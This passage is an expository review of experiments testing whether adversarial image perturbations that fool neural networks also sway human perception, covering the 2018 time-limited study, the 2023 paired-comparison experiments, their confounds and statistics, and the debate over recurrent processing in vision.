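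However, while the false condition shows that perturbations can push people's choices toward a particular class, it doesn't show people rejecting a correct answer. The comparison with the flipped control does involve correct answers, but it is open to the obfuscation objection. The conclusion that people mistake dogs for cats *because* the perturbation adds something catlike therefore depends on assuming that the influence found in the false condition also causes the extra errors relative to the flipped control.

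The results by class pair give a faint reason to doubt that one mechanism caused both the bias in the false condition and the worse performance on perturbed than on flipped images. If it did, the pairs should rank in roughly the same order on both. Spiders and snakes had the strongest bias in the false condition but the highest p-value against the flipped control. Broccoli and cabbage had the weakest bias but the largest share of participants who did worse on perturbed than on flipped images (72%, compared with 67% for spiders and snakes and 63% for cats and dogs). This is weak evidence, because the differences and the groups are small and p-values are a poor measure of effect size, especially as spiders and snakes had the fewest participants. The results fit the possibility that obfuscation contributes more to the errors in some pairs than in others.

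A perturbation could also bias answers towards a particular class in more than one way. Someone shown an altered aeroplane and asked "spider or snake?" might briefly see a snake. Or they might see an aeroplane with some curved lines on it and decide that curved lines suit "snake" better. Both would produce the same button press and push the rate of "snake" answers above 50%.

### Similar animals, wrong buttons and changed classes

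A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues for a machine-learning conference pointed out that cats and dogs look alike when seen briefly, and suspected that this could explain the results. The resemblance surely explains some of the mistakes, but it is the same for the clean, perturbed and flipped versions of a photograph, so it can't explain a difference between them. In the false condition, it should make the choice between "cat" and "dog" more random, if anything.

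The similarity of the classes limits how far the finding extends. When the correct answer was available, the alternative was always broadly similar to it. A perturbation that makes a hurried viewer mistake a cabbage for broccoli might not make them mistake it for a lorry.

Another reviewer wondered whether people had pressed the wrong button, since the button assignments changed between sessions. Some probably did, but the clean, perturbed and flipped images appeared in the same sessions with the same buttons, so these mistakes should be about equally common for all of them. They raise every error rate and shrink the differences between them, which makes an effect harder to find. In the false condition, they pull the rate towards 50%.

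The alteration might also have changed the picture's true class, so that "cat" is no longer a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that if the altered features look meaningful to people, the image could be becoming more like a real example of the target class. They reply that in most cases the original class was still obvious on a longer look. The September slides give figures for one photograph, a spider altered towards "snake". Four of the 6 people who saw it briefly called it a snake, and none of the 13 who saw it at length did. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single photograph that the team chose as an example. The untimed test is more useful, since its participants still classified most of the altered cats and dogs correctly.

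A weaker version of the objection remains. A perturbation could add a few real cat features without turning the dog into a cat. A hurried viewer who noticed those features and missed the rest would be making a reasonable inference from poor evidence. The answer would still be wrong, because the picture keeps its original label under the working rule. But the error would reflect how little anyone can see at a glance more than a strange weakness of human vision.

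### A large perturbation and a narrower title

Veerabadran and colleagues also list the size of the perturbation as a problem, since an ε of 32 is larger than most research on networks uses. The original experiment tested the perturbed photographs only at this size, with a still larger one in the false condition, so it can't show whether the effect would persist with a fainter pattern. It also can't rule out that participants noticed the alteration and let it guide their answers. The later experiments tested smaller perturbations, with an ε of 2 to 16, but used a different task.

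By the time the paper appeared at the conference in December 2018, its title had changed from fooling "both Human and Computer Vision" to the more cautious "both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans". Two of the three published reviews already use the phrase "time-limited", so the title probably changed before the reviewers wrote them. The change was sensible, because Elsayed and colleagues say in their slides that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" when the presentation is long. One reviewer thought the time limit made the contribution "somewhat limited", since people normally look at the world without one.

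The slides also say that people are far more robust than the networks even when hurried. The results clearly support this, but it fits badly with another of the slides' conclusions, that the decision boundary of human vision seems consistent with that of an ensemble of networks. A decision boundary is the line between the images a viewer calls "cat" and those the viewer calls "dog". The perturbed photographs lie on the wrong side of that line for all ten networks in the ensemble, but nearly all of them stay on the right side for people, judging by an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 points. The false condition supports the more modest claim that a change which moves an image towards "dog" for the networks also moves it slightly towards "dog" for people.

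### Repeating the experiment

The first experiment in the 2023 paper is not a replication, because it uses data from the same 38 people, with a new analysis and a new illustration. Veerabadran and colleagues say so and credit the experiment to the 2018 paper. Their supplement includes new experiments with brief, masked images, modelled on their later tests with pairs of pictures. These extend the work on brief viewing to another task, though much of the same team carried them out.

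According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Both people and monkeys responded to the alterations in the predicted way. This supports the idea that a network can find changes that influence a primate's visual judgments. But Yuan and colleagues fitted their network to brain recordings, while Elsayed and colleagues used networks that had learned only to label photographs. The alterations in Yuan and colleagues' study were also, again, conspicuous. A direct replication would need new participants and new photographs, and would be most informative if it included the false condition, where obfuscation is least able to explain an effect.

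## Smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing: the 2023 experiments

In the false condition of the 2018 experiment, the photograph itself gave people no reason to prefer either answer. Veerabadran and colleagues extended this idea in 2023 by designing the task so that people could not determine the answer from the photograph's obvious content. They also removed the time limit and reduced ε from 32 to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

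### Two versions of one photograph

People with unlimited time to look at a faintly perturbed photograph of a vase will say "vase" whether or not the perturbation influences them, so asking them what the picture shows is a poor test of that influence. Veerabadran and colleagues call the obvious content of the picture the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate signal. Unlike a person's answer, a network's tends to follow the perturbation.

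They therefore put two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked which looked more like a cat. Suppose that a version's resemblance to a cat is the sum of c, which comes from the vase, and d, which comes from the perturbation. The choice then depends on

(c + d₁) − (c + d₂) = d₁ − d₂.

The vase doesn't affect the comparison because it contributes the same amount to both versions. Perception is surely more complicated than a sum, but people should choose each version half the time if the perturbations have no effect on them.

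Participants worked online, on their own computers, and each pair of images stayed on the screen until they chose. Each person did 104 trials, including eight catch trials with an obvious answer, such as choosing whether an ordinary dog or a cat was more cat-like. If someone failed one catch trial, or two in Experiment 4, the session ended and the team discarded their data. The team asked participants to use their own perceptual judgment, but also told them that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task.

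Participants typically reported that their choices felt arbitrary, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024). Elsayed and Mozer, who both worked on the experiments, point out that people often use perceptual signals too weak for them to be aware of.

Because screens and viewing distances varied, the attack randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the image at every step of its search for a perturbation that worked on average across these changes. The image could rotate by up to 30 degrees, shrink to as little as half its width, and move by up to a quarter of its width.

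Perturbations built to survive such changes can look a little like their target, as Athalye's did. The 2023 perturbations are therefore small but not entirely typical. An ordinary attack with the same ε, computed for one exact position of the image, might well affect people less.

### Experiments 2, 3 and 4

In Experiment 2, the photograph already showed the class in the question. For a photograph of a cat, the team perturbed one version to raise the networks' probability of "cat" and the other to lower it, then asked participants which version was more cat-like. The other classes were dog, bird and bottle, with about 100 people for each. This design makes the question sensible, because one picture of a cat can look more typical than another. But raising the probability of "cat" might sharpen the picture, and lowering it might blur it. People could then choose the sharper picture without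 responding to anything specific to cats.

Experiment 3 used photographs of other things, each in two versions. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", for example, and the other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. This control is stricter than the upside-down one from 2018, because the left and right sides of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But the same pixel changes can be easier to see in one place than in another, and people might choose the version that looks more distorted.

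Veerabadran and colleagues checked this in a separate control experiment and found that the correctly aligned versions did look more distorted than the mirrored ones, but they report that this did not explain the choices in Experiment 3. The result also supports the suspicion that the flipped perturbations of 2018 were less intrusive than the originals, although the 2018 perturbations were larger and were flipped differently.

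In Experiment 4, each version had a perturbation towards a class that the photograph did not show. An omelette might appear once perturbed towards "cat" and once towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people chose the more cat-like omelette, and in others the more truck-like one.

Switching the question this way deals with both of the earlier problems. A participant who always picks the sharper version, or the more distorted one, will pick the same omelette when asked about cats and when asked about trucks. They will agree with the perturbation once and disagree with it once, for a score of 50%. A score above 50% requires choices that change with the question. However, the question is close to nonsense, and people may interpret it in different ways. That seems more likely to add noise than to bias choices consistently in the direction the networks predict.

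The networks also have 120 classes for dogs but only 7 for bottles, so a perturbation towards "dog" would have many more ways to succeed. For Experiment 4, the team corrected this by randomly leaving out classes from the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

The table shows the results, averaged over the four perturbation sizes. The bias is how often people chose the predicted version, in percentage points above 50%. The last column gives the correlation, across images, between the human bias and the bias of a network the team had not used to compute the perturbations.

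| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Bias (95% confidence interval) | Correlation with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More and less like the class shown | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.13 |
| 3 | Towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.29 |
| 4 | Towards two different other classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

In all three experiments, the bias was reliably above zero for every class or pair of classes, though some classes had more influence than others. The bias also grew with ε in each experiment, and even at ε = 2 it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

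The three designs support each other. Sharpness could explain the result of Experiment 2 but not that of Experiment 4. A strange question might affect responses in Experiment 4, but this problem doesn't arise in Experiment 2. The confounds could still have had some effect where they were possible, and sharpening may well account for some of the bias in Experiment 2. Experiment 4 provides the strongest evidence because a preference that doesn't depend on the question cannot produce its result.

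Even Experiment 4 doesn't show how specific the influence is. Its four pairs (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock) each combined an animal with a manufactured object. A participant could score above 50% with only a vague sense that curved or furry-looking patterns suit an animal and straight lines suit an object, so the experiment doesn't show that a faint perturbation can make a picture look more like a cat than a dog. The 2018 false condition did use pairs of similar classes, but with much larger perturbations.

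### What a choice rate of 52% means

At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people picked the predicted version on 52% of trials. One way to understand this number is to imagine that people respond to the perturbation on a fraction p of the trials and guess on the rest. Half of the guesses will be right by luck, so the choice rate is

p + (1 − p)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.52 gives p = 0.04, which would mean that people respond to the perturbation on about 4% of trials and guess on the rest. The network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials, which gives a p of about 0.71, roughly 18 times the human value.

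Alternatively, the perturbation may slightly influence every trial. Suppose each version gives the viewer an impression of cat-likeness that varies at random, and the viewer picks the version with the stronger impression. The perturbations then need to shift the difference between the two impressions by only 0.05 of its standard deviation to produce 52%, and by about 1.05 standard deviations to produce 85.3%. The ratio is about 21 rather than 18, so the comparison hardly depends on which explanation is right.

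The two figures are reasonably comparable because the network also had to choose between two versions. Its 85.3% result is based on those choices, not on how many images it labeled incorrectly.

An effect this small can't be detected in one person, only across many. Everyone saw all four perturbation sizes, so if the 96 ordinary trials were divided equally, each person had 24 trials at ε = 2. At a rate of 52%, a person would make the predicted choice about 12.5 times in 24, compared with 12 by guessing. Together, the 389 participants would have given 9,336 answers at this size, and 52% of those is about 187 more than half. Guessing would typically differ from half by only about 48.

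The average also hides differences between people. If everyone had the same slight bias, individual choice rates over 96 trials would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 10 points in Experiments 3 and 4, and about 6 in Experiment 2. Some people were therefore probably swayed much more than others. They might have been more sensitive, or looked harder for differences and settled on a consistent way of interpreting them.

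Veerabadran and colleagues mention inattention as a minor reason why the effect in people is so weak, since anyone who ignores the pictures will score 50%. Inattention can't explain much of the gap between people and the network. If people were as sensitive as the network whenever they paid attention, they would have to ignore the images on about 94% of trials. Someone who guessed throughout would get all eight catch trials right only once in 256 attempts, and at least seven right about 3.5% of the time.

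Veerabadran and colleagues' main explanation is that human vision differs from these networks in ways that help it resist perturbations. People learn from a much richer environment than a collection of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and see scenes as separate objects in three-dimensional space. The visual cortex also has many connections that carry signals sideways and backwards, while most image networks pass signals only forwards. For each difference, they cite studies in which networks became harder to fool after researchers made them more like human vision in that respect. The explanation is plausible, but those studies tested networks, so they don't show how much any of these differences protects people.

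### Checks on outliers and visibility

An average bias of a few points could come from a few unusual images. If the perturbations influenced everyone's choice in 4% of the pairs and no one's in the rest, the choice rate would also be 52%. Veerabadran and colleagues checked for this in Experiment 4 by calculating the bias for each image and testing whether these biases followed a normal distribution. In almost all conditions, they found no significant departure from normality.

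This test probably rules out images that swayed every participant, but not images with a milder effect. The degrees of freedom in the paper imply 1,536 image averages per experiment, so each average comes from only about 24 answers. With so few answers, chance alone gives the averages a standard deviation of about 10 points and a distribution close to a bell curve. An image that swayed everyone would be five standard deviations above the middle, where the test should detect it, but an image that added 10 points would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

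The same noise weakens the correlations between people and the network, which range from 0.13 to 0.29. These correlations are low, but they show some tendency for images that affect the network more strongly to affect people more strongly too. In a later experiment, the team also found that some images influenced separate groups of participants, though not equally strongly.

Another concern is that people respond only to perturbations they can plainly see, such as a texture painted onto a clear sky. The team estimated visibility with MS-SSIM, a formula for the structural similarity of two images, and found no evidence that more visible perturbations had more influence. This partly addresses the concern, but MS-SSIM doesn't measure what these viewers noticed, and a weak relationship could have gone undetected. In the bird survey, people who knew what to look for spotted most of the altered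 photographs at ε = 4 and above. Many participants could probably see something odd at ε = 8 or 16, so the results at ε = 2 are the best evidence for an influence that people don't notice.

The team also asked people to name single perturbed images. Participants made relatively few errors even at ε = 16, so the perturbations had not turned the images into pictures of something else. As a last check, the researchers shuffled the data, and all of the effects disappeared, as expected if the original results were not an artifact of the analysis.

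### Convolutional and self-attention networks

If people and networks respond to some of the same perturbations, one possible reason is that the networks are built a little like the brain. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image and combines the results into larger and larger patterns, a design that borrows from the primate visual system. A self-attention network cuts the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. Researchers first developed this design for language, without reference to the visual system.

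Veerabadran and colleagues built two ensembles, one of two convolutional networks and the other of two self-attention networks. They trained all four networks on the same large Google image collection and then on ImageNet. The ensembles were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% for the convolutional one and 86.6% for the self-attention one. They then repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each ensemble. People made the predicted choice on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention ones. By the earlier calculation, they responded to the perturbations on about 3% and 5% of trials, respectively.

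Both rates were reliably above 50%, so the influence on people doesn't depend on a brain-like design. The difference between the rates was not reliable (p = 0.062), but this doesn't show that the two designs are equally good. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 2 points, and 2 points is more than the whole convolutional effect.

Experiment 5 compared the two types directly by showing 396 participants two versions of a photograph, one perturbed by each ensemble, both towards the same class with ε = 16. Participants more often chose the self-attention version as the better match for the class, and the confidence interval for this preference was 10 to 13 points. If the paper measures this from 50%, as it does for the other experiments, people chose the self-attention version on 60% to 63% of trials. This is by far the largest effect in the 2023 work with unlimited viewing.

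Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks represent images more as people do because these networks rely more on shape. They tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a set of pictures that keep an object's shape but replace its texture. The self-attention model had a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model. Perturbations made with the self-attention model also tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph.

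To measure this tendency, the team smoothed each perturbation with a filter that keeps strong edges, ran a standard edge detector on the result and counted the pieces of edge it found. The self-attention perturbations contained more of them. People also tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was 0.16, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.25. This means the number of edges accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the ranking of people's preferences. Random variation in people's answers would make the relationship look weaker than it is, but edges clearly don't fully explain the preferences.

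Experiment 5 also lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both perturbations targeted the same class, so someone who preferred clearer outlines would choose the self-attention version whatever the question was. The team found no evidence that the two sets differed in brightness or contrast, which rules out the simplest explanations of this kind but not a general preference for structure. One could test for that preference by perturbing both versions towards "cat" and asking which looks more like a truck. If people still picked the self-attention version, their choice would have little to do with how much it resembled a cat.

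This would also help explain why the preference in Experiment 5 is so much larger than the one-point difference between the two types of network in the repeat of Experiment 4. The switching question in Experiment 4 cancels the effect of a general liking for one style of perturbation, which Experiment 5 does not control for. The larger perturbations may also have contributed.

### Later tests of small perturbations

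No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of Experiments 2 to 5. The participants' answers are public, so others can at least check the analysis. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed only picture credits and references.

Some later work seems to disagree with the 2023 experiments. *Robustified ANNs reveal wormholes* reports that people's category judgments are "highly stable" when small perturbations come from standard networks. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar contrast in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, where they write that the 2023 experiments found sensitivities shared by people and networks, while the other work found no effect of standard perturbations.

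The conflict is smaller than it looks because the tasks differ. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people made few errors when they had to name what a single image showed. A perturbation far too weak to change what someone calls a picture can still affect their choice between two nearly identical versions of it. To contradict their result, another group would have to run the paired comparison with similar perturbations and find that people chose at chance (50%). The group would also need a large sample, since a study with 20 people and 24 trials each would be unlikely to detect a two-point effect.

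Bartoldson and colleagues report that common attacks fool people who have time to look, and they contrast this with the 2018 experiment. But their three viewers saw tiny pictures, which have much less detail to hide a perturbation with an ε of 8. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether perturbations with an ε of 2 influence people viewing ordinary-sized photographs.

### Altered photographs and covert influence

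Veerabadran and colleagues end their paper by warning that someone might be able to alter a photograph of a politician so that it looks slightly more like a cat or a dog, and they ask whether a similar attack could make the politician look more trustworthy. They did not test this. They worry that software can produce such perturbations automatically, aim them at a chosen effect and apply them to huge numbers of images, while viewers dismiss whatever they notice as noise. An effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. If a two-percentage-point shift carried over to a million evenly balanced choices, it would change about 20,000 of them.

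There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over easily to a photograph of a politician. The experiments isolated it by cancelling everything else that could influence the choice, whereas people looking at such a photograph can usually also consider the politician's party, expression and record. They also see only one version of the photograph and aren't asked to compare it with another. To alter perceived trustworthiness rather than cat-likeness, an attacker would need a network that predicts how trustworthy people find a face, and its perturbations would have to transfer to human viewers. However, the participants used their own screens under ordinary conditions, so the effect doesn't depend on a laboratory.

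Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another member of the team, goes further in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He fears that AI will make it possible to manipulate people with video, sound and text generated for each individual, and he cites the 2023 results as a reason to take this seriously. He showed his audience a pair of images with ε = 2 and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the predicted image than for the other, or a split of roughly 60 to 40.

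This is far more than the 2% to 3% bias he reports from the experiments with perturbations of the same size. But the demonstration used a single pair, which he had presumably chosen for it, and people in the room could see how others were voting. The experiments give some support to his claim that perturbations can push human judgment in a chosen direction, but no evidence that the effect can be made strong or that it can influence what people want or believe.

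The Decoder's *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* also goes beyond the experiments by presenting the finding as one about watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark a picture as AI-generated. Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations computed to make networks assign an image to a particular class. A watermark has a different purpose, and there is no obvious reason it would make a vase look more like a cat.

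Later studies of influence have mostly used changes that people can see. Wei and colleagues used networks to generate handwritten digits that could be read in two ways, such as a 3 or a 7. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. On most images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. They then adjusted networks to predict individual participants' answers and used those networks to generate digits meant to make two particular people disagree. The influence is much stronger than in the 2023 experiments, but the images were openly ambiguous, so there was no clear digit to override.

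*When Agents Steer Human Perception* (2026) takes a similar approach with pictures of animals that blend two species. AI models learned from each participant's answers and then selected pictures on which they expected two people to disagree. The selection succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 35% for random selection. Among the successes, 78% went in the intended direction, compared with 50% for random selection. The models could influence the outcome by choosing which pictures each person saw, without hiding anything in them.

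*Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to practical decisions. It searches for changes in how a picture presents its subject that influence which image an AI system chooses, and it includes comparisons by 154 people. But these are changes in presentation, like those an advertiser might make, so they don't show whether a perturbation of two pixel levels could affect a decision people care about.

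## What the time limit contributes

In the paired experiments of 2023, perturbations influenced people who could look for as long as they liked, so a time limit isn't necessary for an effect. Elsayed and colleagues imposed one in 2018 for two reasons. First, people who recognise every picture make too few mistakes for a small effect to show. Second, a glimpse may leave time for only the first pass of signals through the visual system, and that pass resembles the way the attacked networks work. Their slides list brief presentation and masking under the heading "Feedback", as ways to narrow the gap between the networks and the brain.

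If perturbed photographs cause more mistakes only when people are under a time limit, the brain's later processing may resist the perturbation, or the untimed task may have been too easy to reveal its effect.

### How an easy task hides an effect

In a simple model, a photograph gives the viewer some amount of evidence for the correct answer. This amount varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer answers correctly whenever it is above zero. If the viewer normally gets 75% right, a perturbation that lowers the evidence by 0.2 reduces accuracy to about 68%. If the viewer normally gets 99% right, the same perturbation reduces accuracy only to 98.3%. Most studies would miss this loss of less than 1 point, even though the perturbation lowers the evidence equally in both cases.

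More time also improves accuracy on clean photographs, because the eye collects more light from the picture, the viewer can look at several parts of it, and no mask interferes. To establish that later processing gives special protection against perturbations, an experiment would have to show that extra time weakens their influence, not just that people make fewer mistakes.

### Feedforward and recurrent processing

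In a feedforward network, signals travel in one direction, from the pixels to the answer, and each layer computes its output once. The visual cortex also has connections in other directions. According to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, almost every cortical area that receives connections from another area also sends connections back, and neurons within an area excite and inhibit each other. Neuroscientists call processing that uses these loops recurrent, connections within an area lateral, and connections from later areas to earlier ones feedback or top-down.

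The difference is easy to write down. If hₗ(t) is the activity of layer l on pass t, a recurrent network computes

hₗ(t) = f(Wₗ hₗ₋₁(t) + Uₗ hₗ(t−1) + Bₗ hₗ₊₁(t−1)),

where W, U and B are the weights of the feedforward, lateral and feedback connections, and f is a fixed function. On the first pass there is no earlier activity, so the last two terms are zero and the network works exactly like a feedforward one. If a mask could stop the brain after that first pass, a hurried person would be a fairer match for the networks under attack.

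Recognising objects depends mainly on the ventral stream, a chain of areas from the primary visual cortex to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Beyond core object recognition* describes a widely held view that one feedforward sweep along this chain is largely enough to recognise an object despite changes in position, size or rotation, whereas partly hidden objects need more. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* questions whether one sweep is enough, because IT neurons keep changing their responses even when the image stays the same.

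Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, looked for images on which recurrent loops matter. They reasoned that primates should beat feedforward networks on such images, and that the brain should need extra time for them. They used behavioural tests to find these "challenge" images and then recorded from the IT cortex. Object identity could be decoded from IT activity accurately enough to account for behaviour, but about 30 milliseconds later for challenge images than for control images that primates recognised equally well. In the published version, Kar et al. (2019) report that feedforward networks predicted the late activity poorly, although very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent networks did better.

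These findings make it plausible that later processing corrects some errors that a feedforward network would make. But the challenge images were ordinary hard images without adversarial perturbations. Recurrent processing that helps with an awkward viewpoint may not help with an adversarial perturbation.

### What a mask interrupts

According to the usual theory, signals from the picture first travel up the ventral stream. By the time feedback returns to the early visual areas, those areas are processing the mask, so the feedback no longer matches their activity. The mask therefore disrupts feedback processing but not the first pass. Studies support this by finding that masks do more harm when recognition is harder. For instance, *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites an animal-detection test in which a mask hurt performance more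 when the animals were further away.

The timing of the 2018 experiment doesn't fit the theory neatly. According to the same paper, feedback can reach the area just below in as little as 10 milliseconds, but the mask came 63 milliseconds after the picture. If the mask's signals travel at the same speed as the picture's, each area has about 63 milliseconds before the mask's signals arrive. That is long enough for neighbouring areas to exchange signals several times, and about twice the extra delay that Kar and his team measured. A loop through the whole ventral stream takes longer, so the mask is more likely to interrupt it. Elsayed and colleagues support the claim that brief presentation limits feedback by citing Potter and colleagues (2014), who showed pictures for 13 milliseconds each, about a fifth as long as in the 2018 experiment.

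Shorter viewing may even make the brain rely more on recurrent processing. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* recorded people's brain activity as they watched rapid streams of pictures. With shorter viewing times, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, which the paper interprets as a disruption of the initial sweep. Information about the object's category peaked later, which the paper attributes to recurrent activity that makes up for the reduced input. If this interpretation is right, brief presentation disrupts the first pass and leaves some recurrent processing in place, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2018 design needs.

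Feedback may also matter in rapid recognition. MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates* describes a study, following up on work by Kar and his team, that tested the role of signals the prefrontal cortex sends back to the IT cortex. A mask probably reduces recurrent processing, especially over long routes, but we cannot assume that a person who saw a picture for 63 milliseconds used only a feedforward pass.

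### Does feedback protect people?

Elsayed and colleagues observed that their images fooled people only when viewing time was short, and concluded that lateral and top-down connections are relevant to human robustness. They offer two explanations. People with enough time may be fundamentally harder to fool because of these connections, in which case engineers could try to copy them. Alternatively, people with enough time may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different perturbations, which an attacker can't find using feedforward networks because they lack these connections. In that case, an attacker with a good recurrent model of human vision could mislead people however long they looked.

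Research on the brain suggests one way the first explanation could work. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines electrical recordings from 31 people with brain scans of 27. It reports that recurrent activity shifts the features represented in a later visual area from medium to high complexity. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often changed edges and textures. Such changes might lose influence once the brain represents the picture using more complex features. This is speculation, since the recordings did not involve adversarial images.

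Both explanations assume that unhurried people are immune to these perturbations, and the evidence for that in 2018 was thin. The paper's figures on long viewing come from the email survey of 13 people about a single spider. None of the 13 called it a snake, while four of the six hurried viewers did. If viewing time made no difference, all four "snake" answers would come from the hurried viewers only about once in 260 times, so time probably did help with this hand-picked picture. But the survey could easily have missed a weaker effect on unhurried viewers. If 9% of them took the spider for a snake, a group of 13 would include no such viewer about 29% of the time.

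### Cats and dogs without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues ran a better test online, an untimed cat-or-dog task with the same large ε of 32. The gap between adversarial and flipped images was 4.6 points, but the published t value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7 points.

Since people make fewer errors when they have time, equal gaps in percentage points don't mean equal influence. In the model described earlier, the rise from 8.9% errors on the flipped images to 13.5% on the adversarial ones corresponds to losing about 0.24 standard deviations of evidence. If the hurried viewers got 25% of the control images wrong, a figure chosen for illustration, the brief-presentation gap of 4 to 9 points would correspond to a loss of 0.12 to 0.26. By this measure, the perturbations affected unhurried people about as much as hurried ones, and perhaps more. The comparison is rough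 because the participants, screens and class pairs differed, but it provides no evidence that unlimited time removed the effect.

Obfuscation may explain the untimed gap, but the gap weakens the argument about feedback either way. If obfuscation does explain it, obfuscation could also explain much of the similar gap under brief presentation, which would then be poor evidence of an adversarial effect that feedback removes. If the untimed gap instead comes from catlike or doglike features in the perturbation, those features still mislead people when feedback has enough time to act.

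The false condition avoids the problem of obfuscation, but the 2018 paper reports it only for brief presentation. The closest untimed equivalent is the 2023 task with two versions of an omelette, in which perturbations from feedforward networks biased people's choices at an ε as low as 2. This contradicts the strict form of both explanations, but later processing could still reduce the perturbations' influence without removing it.

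To test the weaker claim, researchers would need to vary the viewing time while keeping the images and the question the same. The brief, masked versions of the paired tasks in the 2023 supplement come closer to this than a comparison between the 2018 task and the untimed ones, but the paper's main text doesn't compare the size of the bias with and without a time limit. Such a comparison could also be misleading, because a mask makes two nearly identical pictures harder to tell apart, which pulls choices towards 50%. The bias could therefore look weaker under brief presentation even if the mask had removed some protection.

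### The same images at different viewing times

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, studied perturbations made with robust networks, which are trained on adversarial images so that they are hard to fool. In the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, they showed people some of the perturbed images for 17 to 800 milliseconds and then had them choose one of nine classes. They limited the total Euclidean size of each perturbation, not the change to any single pixel. This limit corresponds to a typical change of about 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

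The perturbations disrupted people's answers at a largely stable rate across viewing times. The effects the team first measured at 200 milliseconds persisted at 800, and shorter times increased them only modestly or not at all. If extra viewing time protected strongly against perturbations in general, the disruption should have fallen steeply as the time increased.

This result has two limits as evidence about feedback. Perturbations from robust networks differ from those that Elsayed and colleagues used, so more viewing time might help people resist one kind but not the other. The supplement also describes each trial as a start button, a flashed image and a screen of choices, with no mask between the image and the choices. Without a mask, the brain can keep processing the image after a 17-millisecond flash, including through recurrent processing. The experiment shows that longer exposure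 offers little protection against these images, but it does not show what would happen if recurrent processing were interrupted.

### Recurrent networks

If loops protect people, adding them to artificial networks might protect them too. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 that reported greater robustness to adversarial attacks. Paiton and colleagues studied networks with lateral connections, and Huang and colleagues studied networks with feedback between layers.

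Such results can make recurrent networks look more robust than they are. An attack on a recurrent network has to trace the gradient back through every pass of the loop, and the gradient can become very small or misleading on the way. The attack may then miss damaging perturbations that a better attack might find. A recurrent network can also be harder to fool than a similar feedforward one but still far easier to fool than a person.

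Recurrent and feedforward networks are also less distinct than they sound. A loop that runs ten times does the same calculation as ten feedforward layers with identical weights. Based on their recordings, Kar et al. suggest that extra layers and recurrence may serve the same function, because either one improves a network's predictions of the late IT activity. The 2018 ensemble included a ResNet with 152 layers, and the search still found perturbations that fooled it, so more steps of processing are not enough for protection. If loops do protect people, it is probably because of what the brain computes with them, such as checking a first guess against the details of the picture.

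None of this yet tests the alternative that Elsayed and colleagues proposed, that unhurried people are vulnerable to attacks that feedforward networks cannot produce. A direct test would compute perturbations with the same ε on recurrent and feedforward networks of similar accuracy, then use both sets of perturbations in the paired task with its switching question. If the alternative is right, the recurrent networks' perturbations should influence unhurried people more strongly than the feedforward networks' do, and a mask that disrupts recurrent processing in the viewer's visual system should shrink that difference.

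## Whether people can guess what the machine sees

Networks also give confident labels to fooling images, which show no recognisable object. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made the best-known examples with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes a picture at random and keeps the changes that raise a network's confidence in some class. The pictures looked like television static when the algorithm set each pixel separately, but had edges and repeating patterns when it used a code that generates regular shapes. These patterns included sets of red lines that a network labelled "baseball".

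The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone noticed that many of the images Nguyen and his co-authors had called "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" had something in common with their labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they tested whether people could work out which label a network had given an image.

### Guessing a label is different from being misled

Suppose a few altered pixels on a handwritten 4 make a network classify it as a 7. A psychologist shows someone the digit, explains that a machine got it wrong, and asks her to pick the machine's answer from a list that leaves out 4. She notices a mark that looks a bit like the top of a 7, and chooses 7. Her answer matches the network's, but she saw a 4 all along. She found something like a 7 because she was looking for it, so the match doesn't show that the alteration misled her.

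One of the experiments used almost exactly this procedure, with 100 altered digits. By contrast, in the 2018 experiment with brief presentation, people reported what they themselves saw.

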